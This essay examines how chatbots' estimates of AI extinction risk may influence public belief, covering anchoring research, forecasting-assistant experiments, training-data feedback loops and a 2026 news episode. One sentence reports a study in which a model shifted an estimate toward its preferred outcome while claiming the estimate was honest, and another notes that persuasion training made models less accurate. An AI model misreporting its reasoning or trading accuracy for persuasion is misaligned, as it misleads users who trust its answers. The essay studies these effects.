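The companies that build the leading chatbots also have an interest in what people believe about AI risk, though it isn't obvious which answer suits them. A low estimate could weaken the case for regulation, while a high one could make their products look powerful or encourage rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Since training can tilt a model's forecasts in its developer's favour, a user who asks about extinction should know that the developer has a stake in the answer.

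Disclosure is weaker protection than it seems. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were high. When the experimenters disclosed this, those advisers inflated their advice further, and the people they advised didn't discount it enough to compensate. A language model won't necessarily exaggerate more after a disclosure, but its users may well fail to discount its answers enough.

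The model should state that its developer profits from AI, that this may have affected the estimate, and that it can't determine in which direction. The user can then look at estimates from people without that interest. The model shouldn't write "I was made by an AI company, but this hasn't affected my answer", because it can't verify that claim. Betley and colleagues saw a model adjust an estimate towards the outcome it preferred while writing that the estimate was honest.

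### Four answers to the running example

The models' own estimates in these answers are invented, and the point is their form. The shortest is a bare number.

> About 10%.

This figure may be a sincere estimate, but if the model took it from surveys that also counted disempowerment, it answers a different question. It is very informative for its length, since a user can compare it with other estimates and base a decision on it. But the user can't tell whose figure it is or how much evidence supports it, and will probably take it for something closer to a weather forecast.

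The second answer uses only words.

> It's unlikely, but many experts take the possibility seriously.

This answer is true for almost any estimate from 0.1% to 40%, so it is hard to call dishonest, but it tells the user very little. It combines the model's own view with a report about experts without saying what the experts think the risk is. Both calm and anxious readers will think the answer supports their view, because calm readers will remember the first half and anxious readers will remember the second.

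The third is a refusal.

> Nobody can put a meaningful probability on that. It has never happened before, so any figure would just be a guess.

The lack of precedent is real and worth mentioning. But the first sentence presents one side of a long philosophical dispute as settled, and the same model would probably give a figure if another user insisted. The user learns nothing about what forecasters think, and may conclude that all guesses are equally good, whether 0.001% or 90%.

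The fourth keeps the three speech acts apart.

> In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. I'd say about 3%, but I've probably absorbed figures like those, so my estimate isn't separate evidence. If you think there's a 20% chance that we lose control of AI and a 25% chance that this would kill everyone, those numbers imply a risk of at least 5%. I could move to 10% after a serious incident in the next few years, or to 1% if those years are quiet. The company that made me profits from AI, which may have affected my estimate in ways I can't detect.

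A user can check the first sentence and the arithmetic in the third today, and in a few years researchers could check whether the model's estimate changed as it predicted. The estimates are also consistent, since the present estimate of 3% is the weighted average of 10% and 1% if the chance of a serious incident is about 22%. The admission about absorbed figures is harder to check, because a model may be wrong about where its number came from.

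This answer also contains eight percentages in just over 100 words. A hurried reader may pick one, perhaps the 5%, which only followed from somebody's assumptions, and a journalist may quote "3%" without the rest. A developer could reduce that risk by having the model open with its own estimate and the word "guess", then offer the tournament figures and the conditional if the user wants them. The disclosure should stay in the short version, since a user who doesn't know about the developer's interest has no reason to ask.

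## Do models' numbers shape what people believe?

Many users will remember one number from a model's answer, however carefully the model words it. That number may then shift their own estimates towards it, because anchoring affects people as well as language models.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the best-known demonstration of anchoring in 1974. They showed participants a wheel of fortune that was rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They then asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

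Psychologists often divide the gap between the estimates by the gap between the anchors. The result, the *anchoring index*, is 0 if people ignore the anchor and 1 if they adopt it. Here it is 20/55, or 0.36.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) describes anchoring as one of the most widely replicated findings in research on human decisions. In 2014, the Many Labs project put four anchoring questions to more than 5,000 people and found stronger effects than the 1995 study it replicated. The anchors were true hints, such as "Chicago has more than 200,000 inhabitants." Numbers that people notice in passing seem to have much less effect. In 2020, David Shanks and colleagues could not reproduce a finding that people expect to spend more at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17. A chatbot's reply to a direct question is more like the hint about Chicago than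 the number in a restaurant's name.

People's estimates of extinction risk may be unusually easy to change. The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also surveyed college graduates, whose median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, the organisers gave people ten probabilities for comparison, from a coin toss (1 in 2) to a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. The follow-up both added examples and changed the answer format, so we can't tell which mattered more. Either way, most of these people can't have had a firm estimate to begin with.

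### Experiments with forecasting assistants

Unlike a wheel of fortune, a model's forecast may contain information, so moving towards it isn't necessarily a mistake. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) tested both good and bad advice on 991 people. Each person forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, such as the number of refugees and migrants who would reach Europe across the Mediterranean in December 2023.

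One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, which was told to follow good forecasting practice. A second group had the same model, but it was told to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model that was told not to forecast. The table gives each group's error in standardised units.

| Assistant | Mean error, all six questions | Mean error without the Bitcoin question | Median error without the Bitcoin question |
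|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Helpful | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Deliberately biased | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

The biased assistant's own forecasts were very inaccurate. When the researchers asked it directly, it overestimated the number of migrants by 471%. Yet its users' mean error was 28% lower than the control group's, compared with 24% lower for the helpful assistant's users.

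A question about the computing power of the Bitcoin network explains part of this. Many people guessed far too low, perhaps because they confused it with Bitcoin's price, so an assistant that suggested enormous numbers helped them. Without that question, the helpful assistant did best. The biased one still beat the control group on mean error, but its median error was almost twice as large. Because a few wild guesses can greatly increase the mean error while hardly affecting the median, the biased assistant may have prevented wild guesses while pulling the typical user further from the truth.

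Schoenegger and colleagues dropped the Bitcoin question after seeing the results, so this pattern needs a new test. They conclude only that the assistants did not consistently harm the group's accuracy. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of seeing a number, because the control group's model was also less capable overall.

Other experiments have measured changes in opinion. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that favoured one side, and their answers to a later survey shifted towards that side. In 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues reported that conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average among 2,190 Americans who held one, and the effect lasted at least two months. The largest test, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025,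 covered 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, but the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make their claims less accurate.

The wording and length of a model's answer also affect how much people trust it. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions and answers from a simulated AI search engine. When answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025 that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy.

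### Has the pull reached real forecasts?

Spiro looked for signs that language models had influenced forecasts on Metaculus, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. After allowing for movement towards the eventual outcome, the crowd's forecasts had moved 2.3% of the way towards the models' forecasts, with a 95% interval from −2.7% to 7.3%. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect that small, but the interval seems to exclude a large one.

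This comparison is weak evidence about today's users, though. The later human forecasts date from early 2023, and Spiro compared them with forecasts by models released afterwards, such as GPT-4o, so nobody on Metaculus could have consulted those models. Metaculus forecasters are also more skilled than most people and were more accurate than the three models, so they would have had good reason not to defer to them.

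None of these experiments had a model give people a probability for an unprecedented event. The closest evidence comes from the survey at a Harvard event where a human speaker argued that advanced AI could end humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of 89 people before and after a short talk, a longer moderated conversation and audience questions. Their mean estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

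Of the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, and the group's average rose by 12 points. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Newcomers' confidence also rose the most. There was no control group, the speaker co-wrote the survey, and people answered straight after the event, so some of the change may reflect politeness or may have soon faded. But the pattern is consistent with people being easier to persuade when they have thought less about a risk. That would also help explain why hardly anyone changed their estimates in the tournament, where many participants already held considered views.

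### Narrower opinion, no new information

Suppose a chatbot had given every AI researcher in the 2023 survey an estimate of 10%, and each had moved their own estimate 30% of the way towards it. A researcher who started at x would now say 0.7x + 3%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 6.5% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 14.3% |
| Standard deviation | 23 points | 16.1 points |
| Middle 90% of answers | 0% to 70% | 3% to 52% |

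People's opinions are now closer together, although nobody has learned anything about the risk. A pollster would report a margin of error 30% smaller, as if they had surveyed about twice as many people.

Low estimates change most in relative terms. The tournament's superforecasters would go from 0.38% to 3.3% and its AI experts from 3% to 5.1%, shrinking the gap between them from a factor of eight to a factor of 1.6. Members of the public could move in either direction. In earlier work, Rethink Priorities found that Americans' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was around 15%, while the most common answer was about 1%. The same chatbot would lower the first figure to 13.5% and raise the second to 3.7%.

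The 30% shift is hypothetical. Experiments in which people advise each other often find average shifts of about that size, but Jack Soll and Richard Larrick showed in 2009 that such averages can come from many people ignoring the advice while others move halfway towards it or further. If 30% of the researchers adopted the chatbot's 10% and the rest ignored it, the standard deviation would fall only to about 19.5 points, and most of the extreme answers would remain.

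Two experiments provide some evidence of narrowing. In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students factual questions, such as the length of a border, and let some of them see other people's guesses before revising their own. The guesses converged and the students became more confident, but the group did not become more accurate. In 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that writers who got story ideas from GPT-4 wrote stories that readers rated more highly but that were more alike. Neither experiment involved a model's forecast, and when people did have one, Schoenegger and colleagues found no consistent loss of useful diversity.

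### The loop through training text

A model's answers can also influence later models. People publish estimates of extinction risk, a model learns from them and answers 10%, and then users, journalists and researchers publish that answer. Kauk's study, for example, has the figure in its title. When a developer next collects text from the web to train a model, that text includes the earlier model's number, which appears to be what people think.

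In a hypothetical example, people's estimate starts at 5% and a model's at 10%. In each round, people move 30% of the way towards the model's estimate, and the next model's estimate is halfway between people's new one and the previous model's. After one round, people are at 6.5% and the new model is at 8.3%. After three, they are at 7.2% and 7.4%, and they eventually meet at 7.3%. That figure depends only on the starting estimates and on how much each side copies the other, although the agreement could look like confirmation.

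Researchers have evidence for parts of this loop. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that human forecasts may be in a model's training data or in the pages it retrieves, and the model can copy them. A model with web search can therefore pick up a published number within hours, without retraining. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that models trained repeatedly on other models' output stop producing the rarer kinds of text first, though later work found that keeping the original human text in the training data largely prevents this.

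Nobody seems to have traced a single probability through the whole loop, from a model to people and back to a newer model. In Kauk's study, the spread shrinks among newer models. The loop would produce that, but so would training models on the same human surveys.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A forecast about what people will do can change the outcome it predicts, unlike a forecast of rain. The sociologist Robert Merton gave the standard example in 1948, a sound bank that fails because its customers hear that it will fail and withdraw their money.

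An alarming forecast can also reduce the risk it describes. Suppose the risk of extinction from AI is 20% if nobody takes precautions, and each percentage point in a widely believed forecast prompts precautions that remove one point of risk. A forecast of 20% reduces the risk to zero, and a forecast of 5% leaves it at 15%. Only a forecast of 10% matches the risk that remains after people react to it. In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that at least one such forecast exists if people's reactions change smoothly with the number.

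More than one forecast may also be correct if everyone believes it. Suppose AI developers test their systems carefully while the accepted forecast is below 5%, which keeps the risk at 2%. If it is above 5%, they conclude that dangerous systems are coming anyway and race to build them first, which raises the risk to 12%. Either 2% or 12% would then be correct if everyone believed it. A forecaster can't use calibration to choose between them, even though announcing 12% leads to six times as much risk as announcing 2%.

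An earlier example is the letter Albert Einstein signed in 1939, which warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. That fear helped to start the American programme that built one, although Germany never came close. In AI, Fortune (2026) quotes the researcher Jacob Coxon asking colleagues whether they should really put their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

One model's answer to one user won't have such effects, but similar answers to millions of users might. Conditional forecasts avoid much of this problem. A forecast of "2% if developers test carefully, 12% if they race" stays correct whichever they do, and it shows how much their choice changes the probability. The Harvard survey used a version of this by asking people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention".

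A warning that works is also hard to tell apart from a false alarm. If a forecast of 10% leads to precautions and nothing happens, critics will say the risk was never there.

### How one number spread in September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI labs were "gambling with our lives". His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Coxon said the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed about the danger and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

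The estimate changed as other people repeated it. Maxwell's local news report, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (2026), dropped "more than" from the headline. Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) quoted Hubinger correctly and then restated the deadline. But SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) kept both the figure and the period.

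| Version | Probability | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's post | Over 10% | Next decade, so to 2036 |
| Maxwell, headline | 10% | Within 10 years |
| Maxwell, summary | 10%, "without proper safeguards" | "In the future" |
| Shendruk, restatement | Over 10% | By 2030 |
| SmarterArticles | Better than one in ten | Within ten years |

Some of these differences are substantial. A 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year, while a 10% risk by the end of 2030 is about 2.4% a year. Adding "without proper safeguards" makes Hubinger's forecast conditional. Many versions also left out his view, which GDN Online reported, that the risk from existing models was low.

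Critics mostly attacked the basis of the number. Shendruk called such figures "a hunch with a percent sign" and argued that they rested on an expert's reputation instead of data. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, wrote that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Scribner quoted the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who has given a figure of 10% to 20%, calling such estimates wild guesses. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, doubted that agents built on language models could become superintelligent. Even so, Newport wanted companies to stop building the most dangerous kind of agent and suggested that Congress might act, which shows that someone could reject the estimate and still want precautions.

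The same percentage also meant different things to different audiences. Axios noted that a 10% estimate inside a lab can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while ordinary people wouldn't accept that risk from an aeroplane. Some readers took the post as a blunder, and others as marketing before Anthropic's stock market listing. (Coxon, at least, had given up his Anthropic shares, Fortune reported.)

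It is hard to tell whether the episode changed what people believe. In October 2025, 53% of Americans in a YouGov survey for Yahoo News thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles. A week after Coxon's post, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported a higher figure, and on 30 September Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. These figures don't establish a trend, because someone can be concerned about an event without thinking it likely.

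Figures from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* are easier to compare over time. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Whatever made more liberals concerned had no visible effect on conservatives, and much of the rise among liberals may have come before September.

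Stated beliefs may also have little effect on behaviour. In the October 2025 survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. The political response was more visible. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, organised a briefing for senators, and 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents supported independent safety standards. Hubinger's estimate may have contributed to this response, as may that summer's AI security incidents.

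### Why silence also steers

Despite all this, a model may have reason to share its estimate, because users who get a vague answer or no number may be left with the last figure they saw elsewhere. Scribner's article, for example, reports that the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the risk at 99.99%. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* cites the philosopher Toby Ord on the drawbacks of leaving risk assessments vague.

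A model can correct some of these numbers without knowing anything about the risk. If a user writes that Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, expects a 10% chance of extinction by 2030, the model can point out that he said "within the next decade" and was giving a personal view. This kind of correction is the easiest to justify because anyone can check it.

Even a mediocre estimate could help people whose own estimates are extreme. Suppose the true risk is 1%. In the example with the 2023 survey, moving everyone 30% of the way to 10% would cut the researchers' root-mean-square error from about 28 points to 21, because the people who said 50% or 90% would move a long way in the right direction. But the median estimate would go from 4 points too high to 5.5 points too high. This resembles the results for the biased assistant, where large errors shrank while the typical error grew.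 Whether such advice does good therefore depends on whether extreme or typical opinions have more influence on a society's decisions.

A user who has never seen an estimate also has more reason to change their mind in response to a model's number than one who already knows the surveys the model probably learned from.

Asking the question can itself influence people, though. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part in the survey because he thought many of its questions took a doomer's perspective. The magazine presents this as an objection that asking about extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity. The objection is weaker when a user raises the subject, but it would apply to a chatbot that brought up extinction in an unrelated conversation.

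### Do the remedies work?

One proposed remedy is to give reasons before numbers. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment with about 290 people, who saw an anchor either before or after background information on the quantity they had to estimate. Their estimates ended up about halfway from the anchor to the true value when the anchor came first, and about two-thirds of the way when the background came first. The paper reports a difference of 0.52 standard deviations, though its averages and spreads imply nearer 0.8.

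That is decent evidence that order matters for quantities with known values. But reasons persuade people too. The Harvard audience heard mainly arguments, and the newcomers changed their views a lot. Putting reasons first may therefore change what influences users without influencing them any less. It is still an improvement, because users can look for faults in an argument but not in a bare 10%.

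Showing the spread of expert opinion should correct the mistaken belief that experts agree on something like 10%. It is less clear whether it improves the user's own estimate, because people could pick the expert who agrees with them. In a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, 48 students read mixed evidence on the death penalty and reported becoming surer of their original views, although larger recent experiments have mostly not found this effect. The list of experts can also anchor the user's estimate, as the "1 in X" survey suggests, because a list that runs from 1% to 99% makes one in a million look like a strange answer.

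The third remedy is to ask for the user's estimate first. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two similar measures with 199 people who were making decisions with AI help. Together, the measures reduced people's reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, though people liked them less. But people who have committed to an answer may also ignore good advice. Ilan Yaniv and Shoham Choshen-Hillel found in 2012 that people made more accurate estimates when they saw other people's opinions before forming their own. This drawback is probably small for extinction, because nobody has shown that a model's advice about it is good.

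Asking for the user's estimate first can also anchor the model to it. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) measured an average anchoring index of about 0.45 for GPT-4, compared with 0.61 in a study of people. If a model that would otherwise give 10% moved 45% of the way towards a user's 50%, it would give 28%, and the user would take this as partial support. Telling the model to ignore the user's number may not be enough, since *Anchors in the Machine* mentions earlier work that found limits to such fixes. It would be safer for the software to record the user's estimate and hide it from the model until the model has answered.

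A developer that did this could also withhold the model's number from a randomly chosen group of users, then ask all users for a second estimate. Comparing the two groups would show how much a model's estimate of 10% changes people's own estimates of the chance of extinction, and asking again a month later would show whether the change lasts.
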